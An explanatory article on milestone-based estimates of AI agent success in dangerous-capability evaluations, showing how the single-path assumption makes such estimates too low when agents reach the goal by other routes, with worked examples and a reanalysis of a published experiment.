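# Milestone Estimates of Agent Success When a Task Has More Than One Route

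## What is a milestone estimate, and where does it assume a single path?

A milestone estimate is an estimated probability that an AI agent will complete a long task, based on how often it completes the parts. An AI agent is a language model plus software that prompts it repeatedly and lets it take actions such as running commands, executing code and browsing the web. The evaluator picks milestones, which are intermediate results the agent should reach on its way to the goal, then measures how often the agent gets from each one to the next and multiplies the rates. If an agent completes the first half of a task one time in twenty and the second half one time in twenty, its estimate for the whole task is one in four hundred.

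Most of these tasks are ones that nobody wants an agent to complete, such as breaking into a network or acquiring money and servers for itself. Developers test whether a model could do them before releasing it. The results can feed into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* sets out an inability argument for hacking, in which the developer lists the ways a model could do harm, derives test tasks from them, and argues from the results that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this kind of argument good enough for weak systems, but thinks confidence should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would be unsafe without stronger safeguards.

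Near that level, the evaluator has to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does, because an attacker can often try again. Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking challenges, describes in *When Success Rates Mislead* a cryptography challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of attempts. At $3.81 an attempt, one success cost about $224 on average.

A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the whole-task success rate, $P$, is the probability that a run reaches the goal by any route. The obvious way to estimate $P$ is to do many runs and take the share that succeed. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But it takes $1/P$ runs on average to see one success, and according to Irregular, evaluators typically do a few dozen runs or a hundred. If $P$ is one in four hundred, a hundred runs will include no successes about 78% of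 the time.

A series of failures proves little by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% rate below 5%. For a rate of one in a thousand, the number is about 3,000. Measuring a small rate with any precision takes far more runs than bounding it, since the relative error after $N$ runs is roughly $1/\sqrt{NP}$, where $P$ is the rate. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, states that estimating the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand event with a 10% error takes a million samples, which is not feasible when a single agent run can take hours. Published evaluations have had too little statistical power even at much higher rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reanalysed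 published data and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

### How the method works

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024). Two later papers describe and analyse the method: *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

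The evaluator usually takes the milestones from an expert's written solution to the task, called the reference solution (or, in some papers, the golden solution). For a DeepMind task where the agent has to set up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address.

Next the evaluator starts runs partway through the task. To measure the step from milestone 2 to milestone 3, the evaluator puts the agent in a prepared state, in which milestones 1 and 2 are already complete. The DeepMind team took its prepared states from the reference solution and did ten runs per milestone. Højmark and colleagues took theirs from the agent's own runs and did a hundred per milestone. They saved the transcript of every run that passed a milestone, along with the number of messages the agent had left, and began each run at the next milestone from a randomly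 chosen transcript. The agent can then continue from a situation it created itself, but this only works if at least one run has passed the previous milestone.

Either kind of prepared state may not resemble the situations a deployed agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the premise that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, and they note that the test does not check it. This problem is separate from the one about routes, and either can make an estimate wrong.

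With the runs done, the evaluator counts and multiplies:

$$\hat P_{\text{milestone}} = \hat p_1 \times \hat p_2 \times \cdots \times \hat p_n, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{s_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of milestones, and milestone $n$ is the goal. $N_i$ is the number of runs that start with milestones 1 to $i-1$ complete, and $s_i$ is how many of those runs pass milestone $i$. The ratio $\hat p_i = s_i/N_i$ estimates $p_i$, the probability of passing milestone $i$ given that the earlier ones are done. The DeepMind paper used a Bayesian version that puts a prior on each $p_i$ and gives an upper bound as its result. When the prior carries no weight, the mean of this version is the plain product of the $\hat p_i$.

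A milestone estimate is less noisy than an estimate from whole-task runs. Take the earlier task with two milestones at 5% each, whose true success rate is 0.25%. In a hundred whole-task runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone, so only about five test the second half. The evaluator could instead do a hundred runs on the first milestone and another hundred, from prepared states, on the second. If each half takes about half the work, the total work is roughly the same. But the standard deviation of the estimate drops from 0.5 percentage points, which is twice the rate itself, to 0.16 points. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is about 9.5 times lower. The chance of getting an estimate of zero falls from 78% to about 1%.

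Højmark and colleagues prove the general result that splitting a task into milestones, with the same number of runs at each as one would have given the whole task, never raises the variance. (Their formula for the variance of a product leaves out some small cross terms, but the inequality still holds if one puts them back.)

Milestones also show where an agent gets stuck. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a paper on agents for security work, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be poor at reusing a state from earlier in a task, but the checkpoint records showed that it had mostly failed to reach that state in the first place. Finding such failures requires no multiplication, so an evaluator can value milestones for this purpose and still distrust the product.

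### Where the single path comes in

The multiplication itself is sound. Let $M_i$ be the event that a run passes milestone $i$ after passing milestones 1 to $i-1$ in order. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(M_n) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

and it does so however strongly the steps depend on one another. But $P(M_n)$ is the probability that a run passes every milestone in order, and the evaluator wanted $P(S)$, where $S$ is the event that a run reaches the goal. Every run in $M_n$ is also in $S$, so

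$$P(S) = P(M_n) + P(S \text{ and not } M_n).$$

The extra term is the probability of success by another route. A route is a sequence of intermediate results that ends at the goal. The planned route passes all of the evaluator's milestones in order. Any other route is unplanned, such as when the agent swaps two steps, skips one, finds a shortcut, or follows a strategy that the evaluator never thought of. Even with unlimited runs and perfect prepared states, a milestone estimate equals the whole-task success rate only if the extra term is zero. The single-path assumption is that this term is zero, meaning that every successful run follows the planned route.

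Both later papers state the single-path assumption explicitly. Højmark and colleagues write that the method assumes the task can be solved only by completing all the milestones in a specific order. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' certificates have a formal condition that the agent skips no milestone and has no alternative route. The variance proof also uses the assumption, since it begins by setting the whole-task success rate equal to the product of the milestone rates.

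Suppose a hundred people each try to bring a birthday cake to a party, and an expert baker writes down the milestones: buy the ingredients, bake the cake, arrive with it. Eighty people buy ingredients, forty of them bake a cake, and thirty of those get it to the party. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30, which is exactly right for the planned route. But another fifteen people bring cakes they bought at a bakery, so the overall success rate is 0.45.

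The success rate depends on the grading method. Outcome grading counts any run that reaches the goal as a success, which gives 45%. Order-enforced grading also requires the run to pass every milestone in order, which gives 30%. The bakery customers succeed only under outcome grading. Runs from prepared states would miss them too, because an evaluator who puts people in a kitchen with flour and eggs, and then checks whether a cake comes out of the oven, will score a trip to the bakery as a failure.

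Højmark and colleagues tried both schemes, which they call "outcome-based" and "idealized" grading, on ten tasks. The milestone estimates fitted the order-enforced rates well but mostly fell below the outcome rates. More runs would not have closed that gap, because they reduce variance, the scatter of an estimate around its own average, and not bias, the distance between that average and the truth. With a thousand bakers instead of a hundred, the evaluator would know the 30% more precisely but would still miss the other 15 points.

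One of the DeepMind tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The DeepMind paper reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a complete attempt succeeds (the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval, with uniform priors). If a model had instead failed forty whole-task runs, which would take more resources, the same kind of prior and interval would give a bound of about 8.6%, or one in twelve. Forty milestone failures support the far smaller bound only because the calculation multiplies four small probabilities, and the product bounds the chance of success only if the agent has to pass all four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say the four milestones need not be the only route to the goal in this task.

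### An older method with nested events

Multiplying probabilities through intermediate events is a standard technique in reliability engineering, where the single-path problem does not come up. Højmark and colleagues describe the milestone method as a close relative of subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed to estimate how likely a tall building or bridge is to fail in an earthquake. The core idea is older, and *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces it to multilevel splitting, for which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work from 1951.

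In the procedure Zuev explains, an engineer has a computer model that turns random inputs, such as the loads on a building, into one response, such as how far the roof moves. The building fails if the response exceeds a critical value. Failure is so rare that a small batch of random inputs will almost surely contain no failures, so the engineer ranks the batch by response and sets a lower threshold that only the top tenth exceed. Exceeding that threshold is the first intermediate event, with a probability of about 0.1. The engineer then generates a new batch in which every sample exceeds the first threshold, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (a technique that makes small random changes to existing samples and rejects any change that takes a sample outside the allowed set). The top tenth of the new batch sets the next threshold, and so on until the threshold reaches the critical value. If that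 takes four rounds, each with a probability of one in ten, the failure probability is about one in ten thousand.

These events are nested because they are all thresholds on a single quantity. A roof that has moved more than 50 centimetres has also moved more than 30, so no failure can bypass an intermediate event. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) still defines subset simulation this way, by a decreasing series of thresholds on one performance function. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work on bringing rare-event methods to language models as "still in its infancy".

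An expert's milestones are separate facts about the world that don't share a common scale. In DeepMind's "Build product" task, the second milestone was signing up for the programming interface of Spoonacular, a recipe service, and the third was installing Flask, a framework for web applications, but an agent can install Flask first. An evaluator can make the events nest by including the order in their definitions, as $M_1, \dots, M_n$ do above, but then the last event is "reached the goal by the planned route", whereas in subset simulation it is the failure itself, however it comes about.

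Zuev's teaching example, a run of heads from a fair coin, shows how a milestone estimate can be wrong when the target doesn't require every milestone. The probability of ten heads in ten flips is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and this product is exact because the target requires every flip to land heads. If nine heads are enough, the true probability is 11 in 1,024, but an evaluator who still treats every head as a milestone will report 1 in 1,024.

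## How do other routes change the probability of success?

If $C$ is success by the planned route, the event $M_n$ above, then $P(S) = P(C) + P(S \text{ without } C)$. A milestone estimate equals $P(C)$ if it comes from unlimited runs and the prepared states are just like the ones the agent would have reached by itself. Because the second term can't be negative, such an estimate is either right or too low.

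Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, draw the same distinction in a general model of agents. They treat a run as a path through a series of states and calculate the path's probability by multiplying the transition probabilities along it. When a task accepts any path to the goal, they instead use the probability of reaching a goal state by any path within a given number of steps. The two calculations agree when effectively only one path succeeds. The same arithmetic applies to routes, although one planned route contains an enormous number of their paths because the state changes with every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes.

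### What a list of routes can show

An evaluator who suspects that there are other routes can list some. Call them $R_1, \dots, R_k$, and let $P(R_j)$ be the probability that a run reaches the goal by route $j$. The probability that a run succeeds by at least one listed route has simple bounds:

$$\max_j P(R_j) \;\le\; P(R_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } R_k) \;\le\; P(R_1) + \dots + P(R_k).$$

The lower bound holds because every run that succeeds by the most productive route is a success. The upper bound holds because the sum counts each success at least once, and counts it again if the run completed a second route.

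In the birthday example, suppose 30 of 100 guests bring a cake they baked, and another 15 bring one from a bakery. Five of the 30 bakers also bring a bakery cake as a spare. The rates are then 30% for baking and 20% for buying, so the bounds put the share of guests with a cake between 30% and 50%. The true share is 45%, and the sum is higher because it counts the five guests with both cakes twice. If the evaluator records each success under only one route, the sum is exact.

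But these bounds apply only to the listed routes. If three more guests had brought cakes that their mothers baked, the success rate would have been 48%, but the two-route list would still have given 45%. Successes by unlisted routes add to the total, so a list gives only a lower bound on $P(S)$. A longer list can raise that bound but can't provide an upper bound, however small the listed rates are. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so a list can't show that an agent is incapable, though it can show that the agent is more capable than its milestone estimate suggests.

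How many routes a list misses may also depend on where the agent is working. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that designers of capture-the-flag challenges (the puzzles in many hacking tests) make them solvable by a single attack path. A real system may have no exploitable weakness, or an attacker may have to search widely to find one. So even if a list covers nearly every route through a puzzle, a similar list for a company's network could miss many.

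### Available routes and chosen routes

$P(R_j)$ is a rate over all runs, including those that never try route $j$. It is easy to confuse with the success rate among the runs that do try it. Let $q_j$ be the probability that a run takes route $j$, and $s_j$ the probability that it succeeds once it has taken it. Then $P(R_j) = q_j s_j$, and if each run takes one route,

$$P(S) = q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + \cdots$$

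where the sum covers every route, listed or not. The numbers $s_j$ describe how good the available routes are, while $P(S)$ also depends on which of them the agent picks. "Some route would work if the agent tried it" and "a run will pick a route that works" are different claims, and their probabilities can be far apart.

One consequence is that an extra route can make an agent less successful. Suppose an agent always takes the planned route and succeeds 40% of the time. Now add a tempting alternative that the agent takes in half of its runs and that works only 10% of the time. The success rate falls to

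$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25.$$

This is consistent with the decomposition. Once the alternative exists, the agent takes the planned route half as often, so the probability that it succeeds by that route is only 20%, which is below the whole-task rate of 25%. An evaluator who put $s_j$ into the bounds instead of $P(R_j)$ would wrongly conclude that the agent succeeds at least 40% of the time.

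Work on attack trees often uses the more generous reading, in which the attacker can try more than one route. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals, some of which are alternatives and some of which must all be achieved. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) considers an attacker who can attempt several alternatives, where each extra attempt adds to the cost but makes success more likely. If the 40% route and the 10% route fail independently, an attacker who tries both succeeds 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46% of the time. An attacker who tries only one route succeeds 40% of the time if they know which is better, and 25% of the time if they choose by flipping a coin.

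*Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022) makes a related distinction in logic. Under its "path semantics", an attack exists if some sequence of events leads to success, even if the attacker needs luck. Under its "strategy semantics", the attacker must be able to find the right sequence of actions whatever the environment does. An AI agent's success rate corresponds to neither, because a route can exist that the agent rarely finds, and the agent can succeed often without a strategy that always works.

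Data about attacks may cover only one of the two factors. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques that attackers have used in real campaigns. It estimates a technique's probability from how often attackers used it compared with other techniques for the same purpose. In its illustration, attackers use one technique for stealing credentials in 77% of campaigns and another in 2%. These figures are closer to $q_j$ than to $s_j$, and the paper notes that the database doesn't record how often a technique succeeds. Tests from prepared states have the opposite gap, since they can measure how well an agent does on a route without measuring how often it takes that route.

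There is some evidence that agents choose badly. Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs by five hacking systems and attributed 16% of the failures to "premature commitment", in which the agent pursues one line of attack at length without exploring enough and misses easier alternatives. They think the agents can't tell how many steps a path will take. The 16% is a share of failures, so we can't infer from it how many of those runs would have succeeded on the easier path. When the researchers gave agents a way to assess difficulty, the rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of failures from missing tools or knowledge stayed the same. Not all of that drop comes from better choices of route, but it suggests that $q_j$ depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that route choices measured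 in one setup will hold in another.

A bad route matters much less if the agent can turn back. Suppose that in the 40% and 10% example the agent always returns to the planned route after the alternative fails, and still has a 40% chance of success there. A run that starts with the alternative then succeeds 46% of the time, and the overall rate is 43%, slightly higher than the 40% it would be without the alternative. The alternative lowers the success rate only if trying it uses up something the agent needs, such as time, money or room in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once).

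### Three worked cases

Take a task with four milestones, each with a success rate of 10% given the ones before. The milestone estimate is $0.1^4$, or 0.01%.

**A separate shortcut.** Suppose that in 2% of runs the agent tries a shortcut that bypasses all the milestones before the goal, and that the shortcut works a quarter of the time. This adds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5%, for a total of about 0.51%, so the milestone estimate is too low by a factor of 51. The evaluator could easily miss the shortcut. In a hundred whole-task runs, there is about a 13% chance that the agent never tries it and about a 60% chance that no run succeeds by any route.

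Someone who can keep starting new runs needs about 10,000 runs on average to succeed by the planned route, but about 200 when the shortcut is counted. If the shortcut is also quick, the gap in total work is even wider. Achille and Soatto measure the work of repeated trials by dividing the length of a trial by its probability of success, and choose the cutoff that makes this ratio smallest. Suppose a full run takes ten hours, but an attempt at the shortcut takes at most one. Someone who stops every run after an hour needs about 200 hours per success, compared with up to 100,000 hours by the planned route.

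**A skipped stage.** Now suppose that there is no shortcut around the whole task, but that an agent at milestone 1 sometimes reaches milestone 3 directly. It goes on to milestone 2 in 10% of cases, as before, and jumps to milestone 3 in another 5%. The whole-task success rate is

$$0.1 \times (0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.05) \times 0.1 = 0.0006,$$

or 0.06%, six times the milestone estimate. The jump is half as likely as the step to milestone 2, but a run that takes the normal way still has to get from milestone 2 to milestone 3, and only 1% of runs that reach milestone 1 manage both steps.

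The evaluator might notice the jumps and count them as passes at milestone 2. This barely helps if the next round of tests still starts from a reference solution that stops at milestone 2. The rate at milestone 2 rises to 15%, but the estimate rises only to 0.015%, because the calculation treats the jumpers as if they still had to complete milestone 3. If the next round starts from the agent's own transcripts, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a third of the starting points already have milestone 3 complete. The rate at milestone 3 is then 40%, and the estimate is 0.06%, which is correct.

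Suppose an agent has to fix three bugs, in any order, and fixes all three in 60% of runs. It is equally likely to use any of the six possible orders. If the evaluator's milestones require fixing bug A, then B, then C, only a sixth of the successful runs qualify, so even a perfect estimate of success by that route is 10%. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords and debugging large codebases as tasks with this problem.

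The underestimate is smaller if the agent tends to fix the bugs in the evaluator's order. If half of its successful runs do so, the estimate is 30%. The size of the underestimate also depends on what the evaluator counts as passing a milestone, because the factor of six comes from requiring a particular order. Suppose the evaluator checks only whether the agent fixes bug A at some point, and then does the same for B and for C from prepared states. If the bugs don't affect one another and are equally hard, each rate is about 84%, and the product is the correct 60%.

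### Why longer routes tend to make the error worse

The relative size of the error is clearest as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(S)}{P(C)} = 1 + \frac{P(S \text{ without } C)}{P(C)}.$$

Every extra milestone with a success rate below 100% makes $P(C)$ smaller, so the ratio grows unless the other routes become rarer just as fast. In the shortcut example they don't become rarer, because the shortcut adds 0.5 percentage points whether the planned route has two milestones or six.

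The ratio can grow even when the other routes get longer too. Suppose that from every point in the task the agent has a 10% chance of reaching the next milestone and a 5% chance of skipping to the one after it. The table gives the whole-task success rate for this agent and for one with the fixed shortcut. The ratio of each rate to the milestone estimate is in brackets.

| Number of milestones | Milestone estimate | True rate with the shortcut | True rate with jumps |
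|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% (1.5 times) | 6% (6 times) |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% (51 times) | 0.41% (41 times) |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% (5,001 times) | 0.03% (301 times) |

With jumps, the agent's actual success rate falls from 6% to 0.03% as the task gets longer. But the milestone estimate falls much faster, because a longer task has more places to jump and more ways to combine the jumps. Something similar happens when the steps can be done in any order. There are 2 ways to order two steps, 24 ways to order four and 720 ways to order six, so if every order is equally likely, the estimate is too low by those factors.

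An evaluator can cause the same problem by choosing more milestones for the same task. Each added milestone can disqualify some successful runs from the planned route but can't qualify new ones, so $P(C)$ stays the same or falls while $P(S)$ doesn't change.

A longer task doesn't always have a larger bias, though. Suppose the task in the skipped-stage case had five more milestones before milestone 1, and no run could avoid them. They would reduce the milestone estimate and the true rate in the same proportion, so the ratio would still be six. The length that matters is that of the stretch the other route avoids. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be larger in complex real-world tasks, because a fixed set of milestones is less likely to cover all the ways of solving them. That is plausible as a claim about what complex tasks are usually like, but a long task could still have only one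 route.

### When the estimate is too high

The guarantee that a milestone estimate is never too high depends on the prepared states. The chain rule needs the success rate among runs in which the agent reached the previous milestone on its own. When the evaluator starts the agent from a reference solution, the expert may already have made a choice that the agent would have made differently.

Suppose a programming task has two milestones, a working parser (a program that reads a data file) and a finished application. The agent gets a parser working in half of its runs. In 90% of those runs, it picks a design from which it can't finish the application. In the other 10%, it picks the expert's design and finishes the application 40% of the time. Its whole-task success rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%. But the evaluator tests the second milestone with the expert's parser already in place, measures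 40%, and reports 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The estimate is ten times too high because the test skips the choice of design, which the agent usually gets wrong.

These numbers are invented, but agents do sometimes fail to reach the branch that an evaluator wants to study. *Beyond End-to-End Success* reports that in one of its secondary tasks, agents rarely reached the branch needed for the intended comparison. Starting them at that branch would have produced plenty of data on their performance there, but it would not have shown how rarely they reach it on their own.

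Starting from the agent's own transcripts corrects the estimate in the parser example. Only a tenth of the transcripts that passed the first milestone would contain the expert's design, so the measured rate for the second would be 4% and the estimate would be the correct 2%. But an evaluator's instructions can still influence which route the agent takes. Højmark and colleagues used the same prompt in the milestone tests and the whole-task runs, and it asked the agent to submit its intermediate results at specific points. Using the same prompt makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but the request may have kept agents closer to the planned route. The size of this effect can't be measured from the whole-task rates, because those runs included the same request.

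Prepared states can also lower the estimate for a reason unrelated to missing routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. Suppose this factor is the agent's plan. In 10% of campaigns the agent settles on a sound plan and passes both milestones, and in the rest it passes neither. An agent started from a prepared state has to make a new plan, which is also sound 10% of the time. Multiplying the two milestone rates gives 1%, although the true success rate is 10%, because the calculation counts the chance of finding a sound plan at every milestone when a real campaign has to find one only once.

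For a safety case, an estimate that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low, because it overstates the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment. This transport assumption has to hold whatever has happened so far in the campaign. It holds in the parser example, where the true chance is either 40% or zero and the measured rate is 40%. It fails in the hidden plan example, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second, but the measured rate is 10%.

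Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose an agent takes the planned route in half of its runs and an unplanned route in the other half, and each route succeeds 40% of the time. If the evaluator's prepared states always steer the agent onto the planned route, the milestone estimate is 40%. This equals the whole-task success rate, even though half of the successes come by a route the evaluator never measured.

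## How far off were milestone estimates when they were checked?

Only one published experiment seems to have compared milestone estimates with whole-task success rates on the same tasks. Højmark and colleagues ran it in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The milestone estimates were below the whole-task success rate on all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average. About 12 of those points came from runs that reached the goal without passing every milestone in order.

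### The experiment

The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved running commands in a terminal, writing Python, and solving logic and maths problems. Four came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The researchers chose tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one. In "scavenger hunt", for example, the agent moves through a series of folders, and each text file it opens contains a puzzle that leads to the next file. In "freon volume", it calculates quantities of a refrigerant under various conditions. GPT-3.5 did four of the easier tasks and GPT-4o did the other six.

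Højmark and colleagues ran the agent on each whole task 100 times, with a limit of 30 messages per run. They compared these runs with the milestone runs, which continued from the agent's own transcripts. An agent passed a milestone only if it submitted the correct value when prompted for it.

The researchers graded the same 100 whole-task runs under both order-enforced and outcome grading. In scavenger hunt, 46 runs succeeded under order-enforced grading and 79 under outcome grading, so 33 runs got the right final answer without submitting the right sequence of intermediate answers.

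The upper limit in the table is the value that the true rate should fall below with 97.5% probability, if the method's assumptions hold.

| Task | Milestones | Order-enforced rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
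| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |

Under order-enforced grading, only the agent script task fell outside its interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten tasks fell outside theirs, all above the upper limit.

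The order-enforced comparison works as a control because it uses the same runs and estimates, with much the same sampling error. The method missed only once in that comparison, but seven times under the other grading rule. Since only the grading rule changed, bad luck in the sampling can't be the main reason for the extra misses.

### Splitting the gap

The difference between the milestone estimate and the outcome rate has two parts. The route gap is the outcome rate minus the order-enforced rate, and covers successful runs that left the planned route. The remaining gap is the order-enforced rate minus the milestone estimate, and covers everything else, such as sampling error and unrepresentative prepared states. The table gives both in percentage points.

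| Task | Total gap | Route gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 39.8 | 33 | 6.8 |
| Freon volume | 35.4 | 33 | 2.4 |
| Food sales | 18.1 | 22 | −3.9 |
| Secret Santa | 16.3 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Collatz sequence | 9.4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Marathon pace | 7.4 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Fibonacci square | 4.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Debugging program | 3.6 | 10 | −6.4 |
| Agent script | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Double then double | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
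| **Average** | 13.8 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

The average remaining gap of 1.7 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The route gap is much larger. Of the 582 whole-task runs that reached the goal, 121 (21%) did so without passing every milestone in order. The share was 42% in scavenger hunt and 36% in freon volume.

In the Debugging program task, a quarter of the successful runs left the planned route. The method still looks successful there because the outcome rate of 40% is below the upper limit of 45.2%. The milestone estimate happened to be 6.4 points above the order-enforced rate, which offset most of the route gap. An evaluator who compared only the estimate and the outcome rate would have wrongly concluded that nearly every success followed the planned route.

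### Agent script and poor prepared states

In agent script, the agent has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. The total gap is only 2.9 points, but it is by far the largest in relative terms, with an outcome rate 30 times the milestone estimate. Two of the three successful runs left the planned route. The third followed it, so the order-enforced rate is 1%, still ten times the estimate.

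The researchers attributed this factor of ten to poor prepared states. Only seven of the hundred runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were of low quality. When the agent continued from them, it passed the second milestone only 1% or 2% of the time. When the researchers reran that milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which implies a pass rate of about 61% on the second milestone.

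The estimate should include poor starting points if most of the agent's own solutions to the first half are bad, because its whole-task runs then start the second half from bad solutions too. But seven transcripts are too few to represent what the agent usually produces. Suppose that one in ten of its solutions that pass the first milestone is good enough to build on, that the agent finishes from those 60% of the time, and that it never finishes from the rest. The true rate for the second half is then 6%. But 48% of pools of seven will contain no good solution, and the measured rate from such a pool will be zero however many runs start from it.

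Over many repetitions of the experiment, these errors would average out. The interval would still be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the hundred runs at the second milestone were independent, when they share seven starting points. If all hundred runs failed, the upper limit for the second half would be about 3.6%, well below the true 6%.

For agent script, the order-enforced miss also depends on a single successful run. If the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval, a hundred runs would include at least one success about 26% of the time. Poor prepared states probably explain much of the remaining gap, but chance could also explain a good deal of it.

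More recent work confirms that a bad starting point can greatly reduce success rates, even for much stronger models. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents, including one running GPT-6 Sol, the unfinished work of another agent that had wrongly declared it complete. Success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when the agents started from scratch on one set of tasks, and 21 to 35 points lower on another. Yet in the set with the larger drops, the median starting state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Between 59% and 88% of failed runs on that set ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch.

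The agents that Li and colleagues tested saw neither the earlier agent's transcript nor any sign that the work had failed. In the milestone experiment, by contrast, Højmark and colleagues gave the agent its own transcript, up to a point where it had submitted a correct answer. But a milestone check can pass work that is nearly as misleading as the failed work Li and colleagues used, because the check verifies one result, and the agent may have reached that result with code that nobody could build on.

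Starting from clean, correct work has the opposite problem. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents score above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they must build on their own earlier work, because early bugs spread into later stages. These scores combine new features with damage to old ones, so they aren't success rates, but a drop that large suggests that expert-written starting points can inflate an estimate substantially. The rerun of agent script fits this pattern, since its 4.3% is above both the order-enforced rate of 1% and the outcome rate of 3%, but there were too few successes to put much weight on this. In early trials, the researchers found that human-written solutions could bias the results in either direction.

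### How many of the misses hold up?

Seven misses out of ten slightly overstates how often the estimates were wrong. A rate of 25% measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4 points, and two of the misses were much smaller than that. Marathon pace had an outcome rate of 25% against a limit of 23.2%, and Collatz sequence had 76% against 75.3%. With another hundred runs, either rate could easily have fallen within its limit.

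A fairer comparison, which allows for sampling error in both the estimate and the outcome rate, leaves five solid misses. The total gap is about 2.5 standard errors for Secret Santa and above 4 for food sales, freon volume and scavenger hunt. The fifth miss is agent script, where successes are too rare for standard errors to be a good guide. If its true outcome rate were 0.3%, three or more successes in a hundred runs would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Marathon pace and Collatz sequence have total gaps of about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a miss.

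The noise affects only the comparison with the estimate. Regardless of the milestone estimate, five marathon runs and four Collatz runs reached the correct final answer without meeting the order-enforced standard.

### Did those runs really take another route?

A run counts as leaving the planned route if the agent submits a wrong intermediate value, submits the values in the wrong order, or forgets to submit one. None of these requires a new strategy. For example, an agent could work through the task as the evaluator expected, forget to submit an intermediate value, and still reach the correct final answer.

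Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to other successful paths, but they report only how many runs succeeded under each rule, not what the 121 runs outside the planned route did. In scavenger hunt, an agent might take a real shortcut by listing all the folders at once and opening a later file without solving the puzzles before it. Freon volume has only one milestone before the final answer, which depends on it, so it seems unlikely that a third of all runs got the first calculation wrong and still got the second one right. More likely, many of them skipped the first submission, gave it in a form the grader rejected, or noticed a mistake and corrected it afterwards.

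Agents can recover from mistakes in longer tasks. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems for coding agents, reports 22 tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 got both the plan and the individual functions wrong. The model still completed three of them from start to finish, which the paper attributes to the agent reflecting on its work. An evaluator who had used a correct plan as the first milestone would have counted those three as failures.

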